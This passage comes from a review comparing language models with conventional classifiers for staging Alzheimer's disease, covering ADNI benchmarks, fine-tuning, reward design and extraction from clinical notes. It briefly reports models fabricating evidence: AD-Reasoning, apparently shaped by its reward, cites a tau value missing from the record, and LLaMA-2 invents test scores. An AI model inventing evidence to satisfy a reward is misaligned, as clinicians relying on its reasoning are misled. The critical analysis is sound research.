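| Decision tree | 0.689 | 0.737 | 0.684 | 26 |
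| Random forest | 0.803 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 27 |
| XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.711 | 27 |
| RRL | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 29 |

RRL had the highest accuracy on all three tasks. GPT-4 matched XGBoost on both two-way tasks but was less accurate on the three-way one. Labelling every Beijing patient as MCI would have scored about 46%, roughly nine points below zero-shot GPT-4.

Logistic regression did worse than GPT-4 on staging, even though the regression was trained on about 337 patients from the same hospital. With 64 inputs and so few patients, it may have learned patterns that occurred by chance. A clinic can't assume that a trained classifier will beat a language model.

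Wang and colleagues, who also compared GPT-4's explanations with doctors', concluded that it was "far from replacing" models like RRL.

### The size of the test

That conclusion rests on very few patients. The Beijing test set appears to have had 38, since ten per cent of 375 is about 38 and every Beijing accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of patients out of 38. Few-shot GPT-4 staged 24 of them correctly and RRL 29, so the gap of 13 percentage points amounts to five patients.

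The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 77% for few-shot GPT-4 and 61% to 87% for RRL. If the two sets of answers were independent, the interval for the gap would run from about 7 points in GPT-4's favour to 34 points in RRL's.

A paired test is more suitable because both models staged the same people. It uses only the patients whom exactly one model staged correctly, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many there were. In the best case for RRL, it correctly staged all 24 patients that GPT-4 did, plus five more. If the models were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would still happen about 6% of the time. Any other split with a five-patient gap would be weaker evidence of a difference. The few-shot result therefore misses the usual 5% threshold for significance even in the best case.

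The evidence against zero-shot GPT-4 is stronger. It classified eight fewer patients correctly than RRL did, a difference that would be statistically significant at the 5% level if GPT-4 was right about no more than two of the patients RRL got wrong.

RRL's lead probably also overstates its advantage a little. It was the best of five classifiers on this test set, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. Zhuo Wang, the lead author, had led the development of RRL and would have known how to get good results from it. XGBoost, which the team did not design, classified only three more patients correctly than few-shot GPT-4.

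Cross-validation would have allowed a larger test with the same data, on 375 patients. It tests every patient once, using a classifier trained on other patients. A test on about 130 people would usually detect a 13-point gap between the two models if, for 30% of patients, one model was right and the other wrong.

### What classifiers achieve with and without the CDR

Recent classifiers exceed 90% accuracy on ADNI data when their inputs include the CDR. In *Early Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease Using Explainable Machine Learning on Clinical Biomarkers*, Hashmi (2026) trained an XGBoost model on the MMSE, MoCA, FAQ, global CDR, CDR sum of boxes, age, sex and schooling. The data came from 1,641 people's first ADNI visits. On 247 people held back for testing, accuracy was 94.3%, with a confidence interval of about 91% to 97% and an unweighted kappa of 0.91. Hashmi calls this external validation,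 but these people also came from ADNI. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports 93% accuracy on 727 ADNI records, with the sum of boxes as the main input.

In Hashmi's model, the global CDR counted far more than any other feature for recognising normal cognition and MCI. This is not surprising, because ADNI's criteria require a global CDR of 0 for normal cognition and 0.5 for MCI (Mieling, Yousuf and Bunzeck, 2025, *Predicting the progression of MCI and Alzheimer’s disease on structural brain integrity*). A one-line rule based on the global CDR could therefore reproduce much of the classifier's output.

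Hashmi suggests that primary care doctors could use the global CDR alone to decide whom to refer. But a clinician who assigns that rating has already made most of the judgement that the classifier is supposed to supply.

Accuracy is much lower without the CDR or any cognitive scores. Mieling and colleagues trained XGBoost on the ratio of phosphorylated tau to amyloid-beta in spinal fluid, brain measurements from MRI, a genetic marker, age and sex. It staged 71% of 199 test patients correctly, with recall of 81% for normal, 83% for dementia and only 50% for MCI. The most useful inputs included the spinal fluid ratio, the size of the hippocampus and the thickness of the entorhinal cortex, two areas that matter for memory. Hashmi cites a 2025 study by Vlontzou and colleagues that did better without cognitive scores, reaching a balanced accuracy (the average recall across the stages) of 87.5%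 from MRI and genetic data.

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, used similar inputs and measured the area under the curve (AUC). For each stage, the AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient in that stage a higher score than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Their tree-based classifiers averaged 0.76 to 0.77 over the three stages on ADNI. For MCI alone, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.65 for all the models they tested, not far above guessing.

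*Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers* (Xu and Costen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what each clinical score adds. The study started with measurements of Alzheimer's-related proteins in blood, instead of spinal fluid, from 655 ADNI participants, then added the clinical scores one at a time.

| Inputs | AUC, three stages |
|---|---|
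| Blood proteins, genetic marker, age, sex and schooling | 0.75 |
| The same plus MMSE | 0.84 |
| The same plus FAQ | 0.89 |
| The same plus CDR sum of boxes | 0.95 |
| MMSE, FAQ and CDR sum of boxes only | 0.95 |
| Everything | 0.96 |

The blood proteins, genetic marker and personal details added almost nothing once the model had the three clinical scores. A random forest without those scores recognised only 20% of MCI patients and called nearly half of them normal, while logistic regression with the three scores alone recognised 71%. Xu and Costen warn that all three scores help determine the diagnosis in ADNI, so even the results in the rows without the CDR may be inflated.

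The choice of classifier made little difference. With the three clinical scores, the AUC was 0.954 for logistic regression and 0.945 for XGBoost, with a random forest and a support vector machine in between. A clinic with good clinical scores could use logistic regression, the simplest of the four, without lowering the AUC. Logistic regression did much better relative to the other classifiers here than in Beijing, possibly because it had only three inputs instead of 64.

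Incomplete records hinder conventional classifiers less than supporters of language models suggest. The MoCA score was missing for 59% of Hashmi's patients, and the program filled in the median, although the MoCA hardly mattered when the CDR was available. XGBoost can also use records with missing values without filling them in. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues built a neural network for incomplete records, and its AUC of 0.75 on three-way staging in ADNI was slightly below those of the tree-based classifiers. However, a classifier can't use a test that was absent from its training data, while a language model may have learned about it from its training text.

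### Newer language models on the same patients

Hashmi's 94% and the 77% that Hou and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini both come from ADNI data, but the patients and inputs differed, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence of how the models compare. ADNI's criteria fit in a few lines of text, and a language model given them in its prompt, along with Hashmi's eight inputs, might close much of the gap.

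*Dementia-R1* compares a random forest with language models on the same ADNI patients, though for predicting decline and not for staging. The random forest was right 83.5% of the time. The best language model, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B, reached 80.0%. The paper's own model, also called Dementia-R1, has 7 billion parameters and was trained for the task. It reached 76.9%. Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, MedGemma, reached 73.5%, and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached about 62.5%.

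The random forest had a larger lead in AUC than in accuracy, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.83 for the best language model. A clinic that wanted to see its highest-risk patients first would benefit more from the forest than the 3.5-point lead in accuracy suggests.

The two approaches can also work together. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), researchers used language models to rate depression and dementia from clinical interviews. Zero-shot prompting worked well for depression, but results for dementia were comparable only when the researchers extracted features from the interviews and fitted a regression to them. The language model can then process the conversation, which a regression can't do, and the regression can weight the features.

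The number of labelled patients also matters. Kearney and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini did better than conventional classifiers with only four labelled patients. With about 337 in Beijing, the tree-based classifiers and RRL did better than GPT-4. The tasks and models were too different to tell how many labelled patients conventional classifiers need before they do better than language models.

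For hospitals with hundreds of diagnosed patients, a good conventional classifier does better than a language model in same-patient comparisons, usually by a modest margin. But only the Beijing experiment concerns staging, and it tested a 2023 model that had to answer without reasoning. *Dementia-R1* doesn't include a GPT-5 model in its comparison either. A fair test would give a current language model and a logistic regression the same cognitive and spinal fluid results, without the CDR, for several hundred patients who weren't in the training data of either.

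## The view that a language model should be trained on patient data

A general language model hasn't learned whether the doctors at a particular clinic treat a MoCA score of 24 as normal. A conventional classifier can learn that cut-off from the clinic's past patients, but it starts without any medical knowledge. Fine-tuning a language model on labelled patients is an attempt to combine medical knowledge with the clinic's own practice. The model learns the cut-offs and how much weight to give each test from the patients' diagnoses, and it should need fewer patients than a classifier because it already contains some medical knowledge.

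A fine-tuned model can run inside the hospital, as a conventional classifier can. Most of the fine-tuned models described below have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and fit on a single graphics card.

Small fine-tuned models sometimes do better than much larger general ones. The review *Large language models for neurology* describes an experiment in which researchers turned 615 brain scans into written reports and asked models to choose one of four diagnoses: normal, Alzheimer's disease or one of two rarer conditions. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4o.

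An early version of the idea left the language model unchanged and trained a separate network that used its output. In *Large language models improve Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using multi-modality data* (2023), Feng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 convert each ADNI patient's test results and other non-image data into 64 numbers, which a trained network combined with brain scans. The system's error rate in separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition was 3.6% when GPT-4's prompt included five examples and 11.3% when it included none.

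### From labelled rows to a predicted label

TAP-GPT, short for Tabular Alzheimer's Prediction GPT, reads small tables. Kearney, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis on Tabular Biomarker Data with LLMs*, built it from TableGPT2, a language model that its developers had trained on 593,000 tables, mainly for business use. A prompt might contain four labelled people and one new patient, as in this invented table, where 1 means Alzheimer's disease and 0 means normal cognition:

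| Age | Hippocampus (mm³) | CSF amyloid-beta 42 (pg/mL) | CSF phosphorylated tau (pg/mL) | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 7,600 | 1,420 | 18 | 0 |
| 70 | 7,900 | 1,250 | 16 | 0 |
| 77 | 5,900 | 610 | 35 | 1 |
| 72 | 6,200 | 700 | 31 | 1 |
| 75 | 6,100 | 680 | 29 | X |

A component called the table encoder first compresses each column into a short series of numbers, which preserves the fact that 610 and 700 are values of the same measurement. These numbers go into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model together with a written instruction to predict the missing label. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the researchers' software rules out every token except 0 and 1, where 1 means Alzheimer's disease. The more probable of the two is the prediction.

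A few-shot prompt does not change the model's parameters. The prediction depends on the four labelled rows, where a small hippocampus, low amyloid-beta and high phosphorylated tau go with the label 1, and on what the model learned in training about those column names.

Fine-tuning repeats the process with patients whose labels the researchers know. For each patient, the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. The error is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9, 0.36 if it is 0.7 and 1.61 if it is 0.2. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error. After many such adjustments, the model has learned something about these measurements that affects its response to every later prompt, whichever examples the prompt contains.

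Adjusting all 7 billion parameters would take a lot of computing power, and with so few patients the model might memorise them. Kearney and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the thin matrices could be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so training would adjust 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The table encoder stayed fixed because outsiders can't train it in the released version of TableGPT2.

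### TAP-GPT with eight labelled examples

The first study used data from 333 ADNI participants, 237 with normal cognition and 96 with Alzheimer's disease. It left out people with MCI, so the task was much easier than three-way staging. The table had 15 columns: three CSF measurements, two PET results, six brain volumes, a genetic marker, age, sex and schooling. Kearney and colleagues removed the MMSE, the CDR sum of boxes and three other cognitive or functional scores because these scores are closely tied to the diagnosis.

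They fine-tuned the model on data from 125 people, chose its settings with data from 33 and tested it on data from 67. They used the remaining 108 people's data only as examples in prompts, eight people at a time. The table gives the average AUC over six runs.

| Model | No examples, sentences | Eight examples, sentences | Eight examples, table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.643 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
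| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 0.820 | 0.500 | 0.728 |
| TableGPT2 | 0.631 | 0.608 | 0.589 |
| TAP-GPT (TableGPT2, fine-tuned) | 0.767 | 0.500 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| TabPFN | – | – | 0.778 |

Where a model gave everyone the same answer, its AUC was exactly 0.5 in all six runs. This suggests that the researchers calculated AUC from the yes-or-no answers rather than the underlying probabilities, which would make the figures balanced accuracies.

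Training on data from 125 patients raised TableGPT2's score from 0.589 to 0.886 with tables, and Qwen2.5's from 0.643 to 0.820 with a plain description and no examples. But it also made the models sensitive to the format of the prompt. When the prompt included eight examples written as sentences, both fine-tuned models classified every patient as normal. A version of TableGPT2 fine-tuned on prompts without examples scored only 0.58 on prompts with examples. A hospital that changed the layout of its prompts might have to retrain its model.

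GPT-4.1-mini, without training on patient data, scored within four points of TAP-GPT when its input was written as sentences. Both models' scores varied by about five points between runs, so TAP-GPT's lead is uncertain.

TAP-GPT scored 11 points higher than TabPFN (p = 0.03), but the comparison favoured TAP-GPT. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained on 100 million artificial tables to fill in missing labels, and it has no knowledge of language. It had only the eight labelled patients in each table, while TAP-GPT had also learned from 125 others. Anyone with 125 labelled patients would give them all to TabPFN, since it can take up to 10,000 labelled rows and kept improving as the researchers raised the number of examples to 20.

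GPT-4.1-mini and TabPFN had the same number of labelled patients, so comparing them is a better test of whether prior medical knowledge helps. GPT-4.1-mini had the higher AUC, but TabPFN was more accurate (84% compared with 76%).

TAP-GPT can also generate explanations for its answers. One explanation correctly listed low amyloid-beta and high tau as signs of Alzheimer's disease. Another included the false claim that the disease raises all three CSF measurements, when it lowers amyloid-beta, but the label was still correct.

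### Brain scans and missing values

In their March 2026 follow-up, Kearney and colleagues added four conventional classifiers to the comparison and three more ADNI datasets: amyloid scans and MRI from 1,031 people and tau scans from 610. The task was still to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. Prompts contained eight examples for the original biomarker data and four for the scans.

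On the biomarker data, TAP-GPT did best when the researchers asked it to reason before answering, with an F1 of 0.89. On the scans, its best F1 was 0.64 for amyloid, 0.68 for tau and 0.65 for MRI. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.01 higher on amyloid and MRI, but only 0.53 on tau. Of the three scan types, fine-tuning therefore helped most on tau, where Alzheimer's disease was rarest in the data. Labelling everyone as having the disease would give an F1 of about 0.34 on the tau data, compared with about 0.50 on the amyloid and MRI data.

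TAP-GPT also did better than logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine on all four datasets. But each of those classifiers learned from only four or eight patients, while TAP-GPT learned from 40% of each dataset, or about 410 people for the amyloid scans. The study doesn't compare TAP-GPT with a logistic regression trained on the same 410 people, which a hospital choosing between the two would want to see.

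Whether the data was given as a table or as text mattered less for the scans than for the biomarkers, probably because the text version was a compact list of brain regions and values. The number of columns mattered more. TAP-GPT did worse with all 72 brain regions than with the 16 most informative ones. TableGPT-R1, a newer model designed to reason about tables, had an F1 near zero with all 72.

To test how TAP-GPT handles incomplete records, Kearney and colleagues deleted between 10% and 50% of the biomarker values at random. TAP-GPT outperformed the other models with up to 40% of values missing, but TabPFN matched it at 50%. They then tested the models on 433 people whose records were already incomplete. TAP-GPT's results varied little with the amount of missing data, but TabPFN did about as well. The second test is closer to practice because values in real records aren't missing at random.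 For example, a frail patient is more likely to refuse a lumbar puncture.

The researchers also asked the models to review their own answers to the scan questions. GPT-4.1-mini became considerably less accurate, while TAP-GPT hardly changed. Kearney and colleagues regard TAP-GPT's stability as an advantage for systems in which several models discuss a case. It could also mean that a model trained to output one of two labels rarely revises its answers, even when it should.

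### Fine-tuning on genetic data

In 2025 Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, in *A General Paradigm for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models in Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reported higher accuracy on a much harder task. The models had to sort ADNI participants into six groups: normal cognition, significant memory concern, early MCI, MCI, late MCI and Alzheimer's disease. The main input was a string of 1,079 genetic variants, each coded 0, 1 or 2. They fine-tuned all the parameters of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

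| Inputs | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic variants | 88.3% | 91.7% | 84.3% |
| Genetic variants, age and sex | 94.9% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| The same plus MMSE, CDR and depression scores, some missing | 87.9% | 89.8% | 94.2% |

A simple neural network was 26.2% accurate with the genetic variants alone. Zhan and colleagues attribute the language models' higher accuracy to their prior knowledge and their ability to capture complex patterns.

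A more likely explanation is that the models had been trained on data from the test patients. The study had 1,998 participants, and the researchers expanded the dataset to 60,000 samples by shuffling the order of each person's genes, making about 30 copies per person. They used 50,000 samples for training and 10,000 for testing, and they don't describe keeping all of a person's copies in the same set. If they divided the copies at random, almost everyone in the test set was also in the training set. The variants within each gene stayed in order, so the longer genes would be nearly unique to each person, and a model could use them to retrieve the label it had learned for that person.

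The effect of adding clinical scores supports this explanation. The MMSE and the CDR are among the best guides to a patient's stage, yet adding them lowered the accuracy of two of the three models. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to missing scores, but even incomplete scores should help a model work out a diagnosis. They are no use to a model that is recognising patients from its training data by their genes. It is also hard to see how genes could separate early from late MCI so well, since ADNI distinguishes the two by a score on a memory test. Until the experiment is repeated with no person in both the training and test sets, these figures are not evidence that fine-tuning helps with staging.

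### Rewarding a model for following guidelines

Chen and colleagues' system, AD-Reasoning, labels biomarker values as normal or abnormal in its input text. It combines an MRI scan with six kinds of clinical data: demographics, medical history, cognitive tests, laboratory results, genetics and CSF. The data cover 10,378 visits by 2,619 people in ADNI and AIBL. Chen and colleagues, unlike Zhan and colleagues, describe dividing the data by person. The system uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters.

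Training has three stages. In the first, one network learns to encode the scan and another learns to encode the clinical text, so that a scan and a record from the same visit get similar codes.

In the second, the language model learns to imitate diagnoses that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote from the patients' data. When DeepSeek-V3 named the wrong stage, the researchers had it try up to twice more, with prompts based on the diagnostic criteria of the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association (NIA-AA). If it was still wrong, they told it the correct stage and had it rewrite its reasoning to match. For the hardest patients, the language model therefore learns from reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 wrote after being given the answer.

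The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers about the same patient, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is the sum of three rewards:

- Format: 1 point if the answer has a reasoning section, a diagnosis and a valid confidence level.
- Guidelines: 0.4 × category + 0.3 × biomarkers + 0.3 × cognition. The first part rewards correct use of a diagnostic category, the second covers amyloid-beta, total tau and phosphorylated tau, and the third covers memory, planning, spatial ability and language.
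- Consistency: 0, 0.5 or 1 point, depending on how strongly the reasoning supports the diagnosis according to a separate language model.

Training uses only the differences in score between answers to the same question. Suppose four answers score 3.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation 0.36, so the best answer is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is 1.4 below. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its second-stage version.

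If each part of the guideline reward runs from 0 to 1, the maximum total is 3, and the diagnostic category accounts for only 0.4 of that. An answer with the wrong stage could still score 2.6 if it was complete, well organised and internally consistent, so the rewards mostly train the model in how to write a diagnosis.

These rewards may also encourage the model to invent evidence. Chen and colleagues give an example of an 88-year-old woman whose record shows raised total tau but has no value for phosphorylated tau. AD-Reasoning's explanation still cites "elevated T-tau and P-tau". A reward for discussing all three biomarkers would encourage this mistake.

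The researchers tested two-way tasks only. The full system had an accuracy of 93.3% in separating normal cognition from impairment (MCI or dementia), and 92.8% in separating normal cognition from MCI. Removing parts of it gave these results on the first task:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 90.5% |
| Without the first training stage | 87.3% |
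| Clinical data only | 88.8% |
| MRI only | 71.2% |

The MRI-only version was worse than its accuracy suggests. It recognised just 12% of the cognitively normal people, and its AUC was 0.55, close to chance. Most of the useful information was in the clinical data. Longformer, a text model from 2020 that doesn't write explanations, had an accuracy of 87.9%, so the newer language model may have contributed little to accuracy.

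The smaller differences are unreliable because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. In a two-way task, accuracy is a weighted average of the recall for impaired people and the recall for normal people, so it must lie between them. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.9% after replacing the NIA-AA criteria with those of the International Working Group, but recalls of 90.1% and 87.3%. Longformer's figures have the same problem. The 18-point gap between clinical data and MRI is probably real, but the 3 points from reinforcement learning may not be.

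### MEMOIR-VLM and a leaked diagnosis

In *MEMOIR-VLM* (October 2026), Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a system on data from 1,889 ADNI participants and tested it on 474 others. They reported a balanced accuracy of 91.3% in separating normal cognition from dementia and 68.2% in choosing among all three stages.

A separate neural network produced both results without the language model. It takes in an MRI scan, a diffusion scan (which shows the condition of the brain's nerve fibers) if available, the MMSE, the MoCA, two versions of a longer cognitive test called the ADAS, and a genetic marker. It turns these into 512 numbers and predicts the stage from them. The language model then answers questions about the patient using written summaries of five similar people from the training set. Gidwani and colleagues did not fine-tune it on patient data.

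The language model, Mistral 7B, named the right stage for 94.7% of 150 test patients, which made it seem the best part of the system, but it could find the answer in its prompt. The prompt contained summaries of similar people, including their diagnoses. The system had picked those people partly by comparing their summaries with the test patient's, which also included the diagnosis.

The researchers then removed the diagnoses from all the summaries. Mistral's accuracy fell to 47.3%, and it classified only one of the 150 patients as normal, although 50 were. Gemma 4, a general Google model with 26 billion parameters, reached 65.3%, and MedGemma, a small medical model, reached 41.3%. A simple majority vote among the five most similar people was right 67.3% of the time, more often than any language model.

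The first author's project page for the earlier version of *MEMOIR-VLM* ranked Mistral first and concluded that a model's ability to follow instructions matters more than its size or medical training. But that ranking measured how faithfully each model copied the diagnosis it was shown. When the diagnoses were hidden, Gemma came first.

Gidwani and colleagues corrected a second problem, which was that the earlier system used the CDR sum of boxes as an input. Removing it lowered balanced accuracy from 93.3% to 91.3% on the two-way task and from 70.7% to 68.2% on the three-way task. Both drops are small, probably because the other cognitive scores contain much of the same information.

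Most of the corrected system's accuracy also came from cognitive scores. With only those scores and the genetic marker, its balanced accuracy over the three stages was 66.6%. Adding diffusion scans raised this to 70.1%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 6.0 points. But a simple classifier did at least as well with the clinical data alone, so the researchers don't claim that scans improve diagnosis. The earlier version reached 59.8% with scans and no cognitive scores. Some image-based systems use cognitive scores only during training. For instance, *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) trains a model to predict the MMSE score from the scan as an additional task.

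### What spinal fluid adds to cognitive scores

None of these experiments shows how much CSF values improve staging when the model already has the cognitive scores. TAP-GPT was given CSF values but no cognitive scores. AD-Reasoning was given both, but Chen and colleagues removed them only together. MEMOIR-VLM was given no CSF values.

The closest evidence is Xu and Costen's experiment with conventional classifiers, in which blood proteins added almost nothing to three clinical scores. CSF would probably add little as well, since it indicates the cause of an impairment better than its severity.

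But this kind of comparison is biased against biomarkers, because the same clinical scores helped determine the reference diagnosis in ADNI, leaving little for a protein measurement to add. CSF measurements might help more in a clinic where the cognitive results are borderline, or hard to interpret because of a patient's poor schooling or weak command of the language.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning the same model twice, once with cognitive scores alone and once with CSF values added. The dataset behind TAP-GPT contains both kinds of data for the same 333 people, but it is too small, and the version Kearney and colleagues used has no MCI patients. If CSF values raised accuracy by two percentage points, and only one of the two models was right for 10% of patients, a study would need about 2,000 test patients to have a good chance of detecting the gain. That is nearly as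 many people as Gidwani and colleagues had for training and testing combined.

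## The view that models should read the stage from clinical notes

ADNI staff give every volunteer the same tests and enter the results in a table. Ordinary hospitals keep much of this information in free text, such as an MMSE score in a neurologist's letter or a remark about unpaid bills in a primary care note. A logistic regression can't use this text until someone turns it into numbers. Supporters of this view therefore argue that language models are most useful for reading records.

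Clinical notes often contain no score. *Functional-vs-Cognitive Decline Heterogeneity in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026), a study by employees of the health data company nference, covered 131,824 patients of American academic hospitals who had a diagnosis code for Alzheimer's disease. Language models found a score from at least one standard test or rating scale in the notes of 42,242 of them, or 32%. Scores are even rarer in hospital discharge notes. In *LLM-MINE*, Shao, Xie and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 to search 992 discharge notes of patients with MCI. The model found the MMSE in 42 of the notes and the CDR in 10.

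Notes without scores can still contain evidence of decline. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Earlier Detection* found such evidence in notes that clinicians wrote before the patient's first diagnosis of MCI.

A model that reads records may have to do three different tasks. Suppose a man's record contains these invented entries:

- Neurology, March: "MoCA 19/30."
- Cardiology, June: "History of mild Alzheimer's dementia, on donepezil."
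- Primary care, November: "Daughter now pays his bills and fills his pill box. Got lost driving home."

To copy a recorded score, the model returns "MoCA, 19, March". To find a recorded diagnosis, it locates the cardiologist's mention of dementia. If the record held only the primary care entry, the model would have to infer the stage from the man's loss of independence, which points to dementia rather than MCI. Only this last task is staging in the sense used in the earlier experiments, and doing well on the other two is weak evidence that a model can stage the disease.

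### Copying a recorded score

Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, tested the simplest of these tasks at New York University's hospitals. They asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, to extract every MMSE and CDR result, with its date, from each note. In June 2023 they ran GPT-4 on 765 notes from patients who had also had a brain MRI. It failed to answer for 23 notes, 17 of them because Microsoft's content filter blocked the request.

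Medically trained reviewers checked 722 notes and corrected GPT-4's answers to build the reference. Two reviewers read each of 309 notes, and another reviewer settled their disagreements. A model's answer counted as correct only if its whole list of scores and dates matched the reference. The table shows the results for the 309 double-reviewed notes.

| | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with all MMSE results correct | 83.0% | 68.0% |
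| Notes with all CDR results correct | 89.8% | 75.4% |
| Invented MMSE results | 3 | 27 |
| Another test's score given as the MMSE | 17 | 19 |
| Correct MMSE score, wrong date | 19 | 23 |

LLaMA-2 also missed 25 MMSE scores. It invented results in roughly 9% of notes, compared with 1% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 confused one test with another much more often than it invented a score, and this kind of error can be just as harmful. A MoCA score of 24 copied as an MMSE score would make an impaired patient look normal, and an automatic range check can't catch this because both tests are scored out of 30. Wrong dates matter less for a patient's current stage, unless the model presents an old score as a new one.

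The CDR accuracy figures overstate the models' performance. Only 46 of the 306 double-reviewed notes with usable output contained a CDR rating, so a program that always answered "none" would have been right 85% of the time, ten points better than LLaMA-2 and only five points worse than GPT-4. GPT-4 found 92% of the recorded ratings, but about half of the 92 ratings it returned were wrong, often because they came from a different test.

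The nference study used stricter rules on a much larger scale. It kept a number only if the note clearly attributed it to the patient and to a named test, and only if the value was possible on that test, which would exclude a global CDR of 1.5, for example. Physicians judged 140 of 154 extracted scores correct (91%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95%).

That figure covers only the study's main set of tests, which excluded those with few samples or poor extraction. The physicians also checked only scores that the models had returned, so the 91% doesn't account for scores the models missed. Biomarkers were harder to find than scores. Among the 42,242 patients with a score, 30% had notes that mentioned amyloid testing or status, and only 11% had a confirmed positive result.

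### Detecting signs of decline

Many patients' notes describe memory problems without giving a score. Du, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing early detection of cognitive decline in the elderly*, tested whether GPT-4 could recognise such descriptions. The notes came from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, and covered the four years before patients received a diagnosis code for MCI in 2019.

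The models had to decide whether one section of a note contained evidence of progressive cognitive decline, but not which stage the patient had reached. A worry about memory, a diagnosis of dementia and a referral for cognitive therapy all counted as evidence, so the task combined finding recorded diagnoses with recognising symptoms.

Du and colleagues first compared GPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 200 sections. GPT-4 was right 86.5% of the time and Llama 2 was right 52% of the time. Adding five solved examples to GPT-4's prompt didn't help, but adding a description of its common mistakes raised its accuracy to 93% on the same 200 sections.

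The researchers then tested GPT-4 against XGBoost and a neural network, which they had trained on 4,949 labelled sections. The test set had 1,996 sections, and only about 70 (3.5%) contained evidence of decline. They also combined the three models by majority vote.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.7% | 91.4% | 80.3% | 31 |
| Neural network | 77.8% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 23 |
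| XGBoost | 79.3% | 92.7% | 85.4% | 22 |
| Majority vote | 90.2% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 11 |

(The 11 errors for the majority vote follow from the overlaps that Du and colleagues report between the models' errors.)

GPT-4 had the lowest F1, but its confidence interval (73% to 87%) overlaps widely with XGBoost's (79% to 91%). The trained models may also have had an unfair advantage, because most patients in the test set had other sections in the training set.

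Voting helped because the models made different mistakes, so two of them usually outvoted the one that was wrong. All three models were wrong about only two of the 63 sections that at least one of them got wrong. GPT-4 handled negations and ambiguous wording better, but it sometimes read too much into a remark or failed to recognise a treatment as a sign of decline. A hospital that already has a trained classifier could therefore gain more by adding a language model than by replacing the classifier with one.

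About 25 of GPT-4's 31 errors were false alarms. Its false alarm rate was 1.3%, so a record with 100 sections and no real evidence of decline would produce 1.3 false alarms on average. A system that stages patients therefore needs to weigh evidence from the whole record rather than rely on a single positive section.

### From three years of notes to a stage

Leng, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system, also at Mass General Brigham, and described it in *A GPT-4o-powered framework for identifying cognitive impairment stages in electronic health records*. They started with 165,926 notes from 1,002 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. About a third of the patients had a dementia-related diagnosis code, another third had seen a relevant specialist but had no such code, and the rest had neither.

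The system uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and works in four steps:

1. A keyword search selects notes from the most recent three years that mention cognition.
2. GPT-4o summarises the selected notes in chunks, in date order, with the date and department attached to each note.
3. GPT-4o condenses these summaries into a single "summary of summaries".
4. From that final summary, GPT-4o chooses normal cognition, MCI or dementia, gives its reasons and states its confidence from 1 to 100.

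Summarising lets the model use a record that is too long for a single prompt, but the final decision then depends on what the summaries include. If a summary leaves out a remark about the pill box, GPT-4o can't use that remark when choosing the stage.

Expert physicians made the reference diagnoses by reading each patient's record from 2016 to 2018 and assigning a stage. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Leng and colleagues excluded patients whom the physicians had placed between two stages, which left 814 patients: 528 with normal cognition, 62 with MCI and 224 with dementia.

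GPT-4o reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.95 on these patients. Two older language models, which turned sentences from the notes into numbers for XGBoost to classify, reached 0.82 to 0.85. When Leng and colleagues put the borderline patients back and used five categories, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.91 on 904 patients and did worst on the borderline categories.

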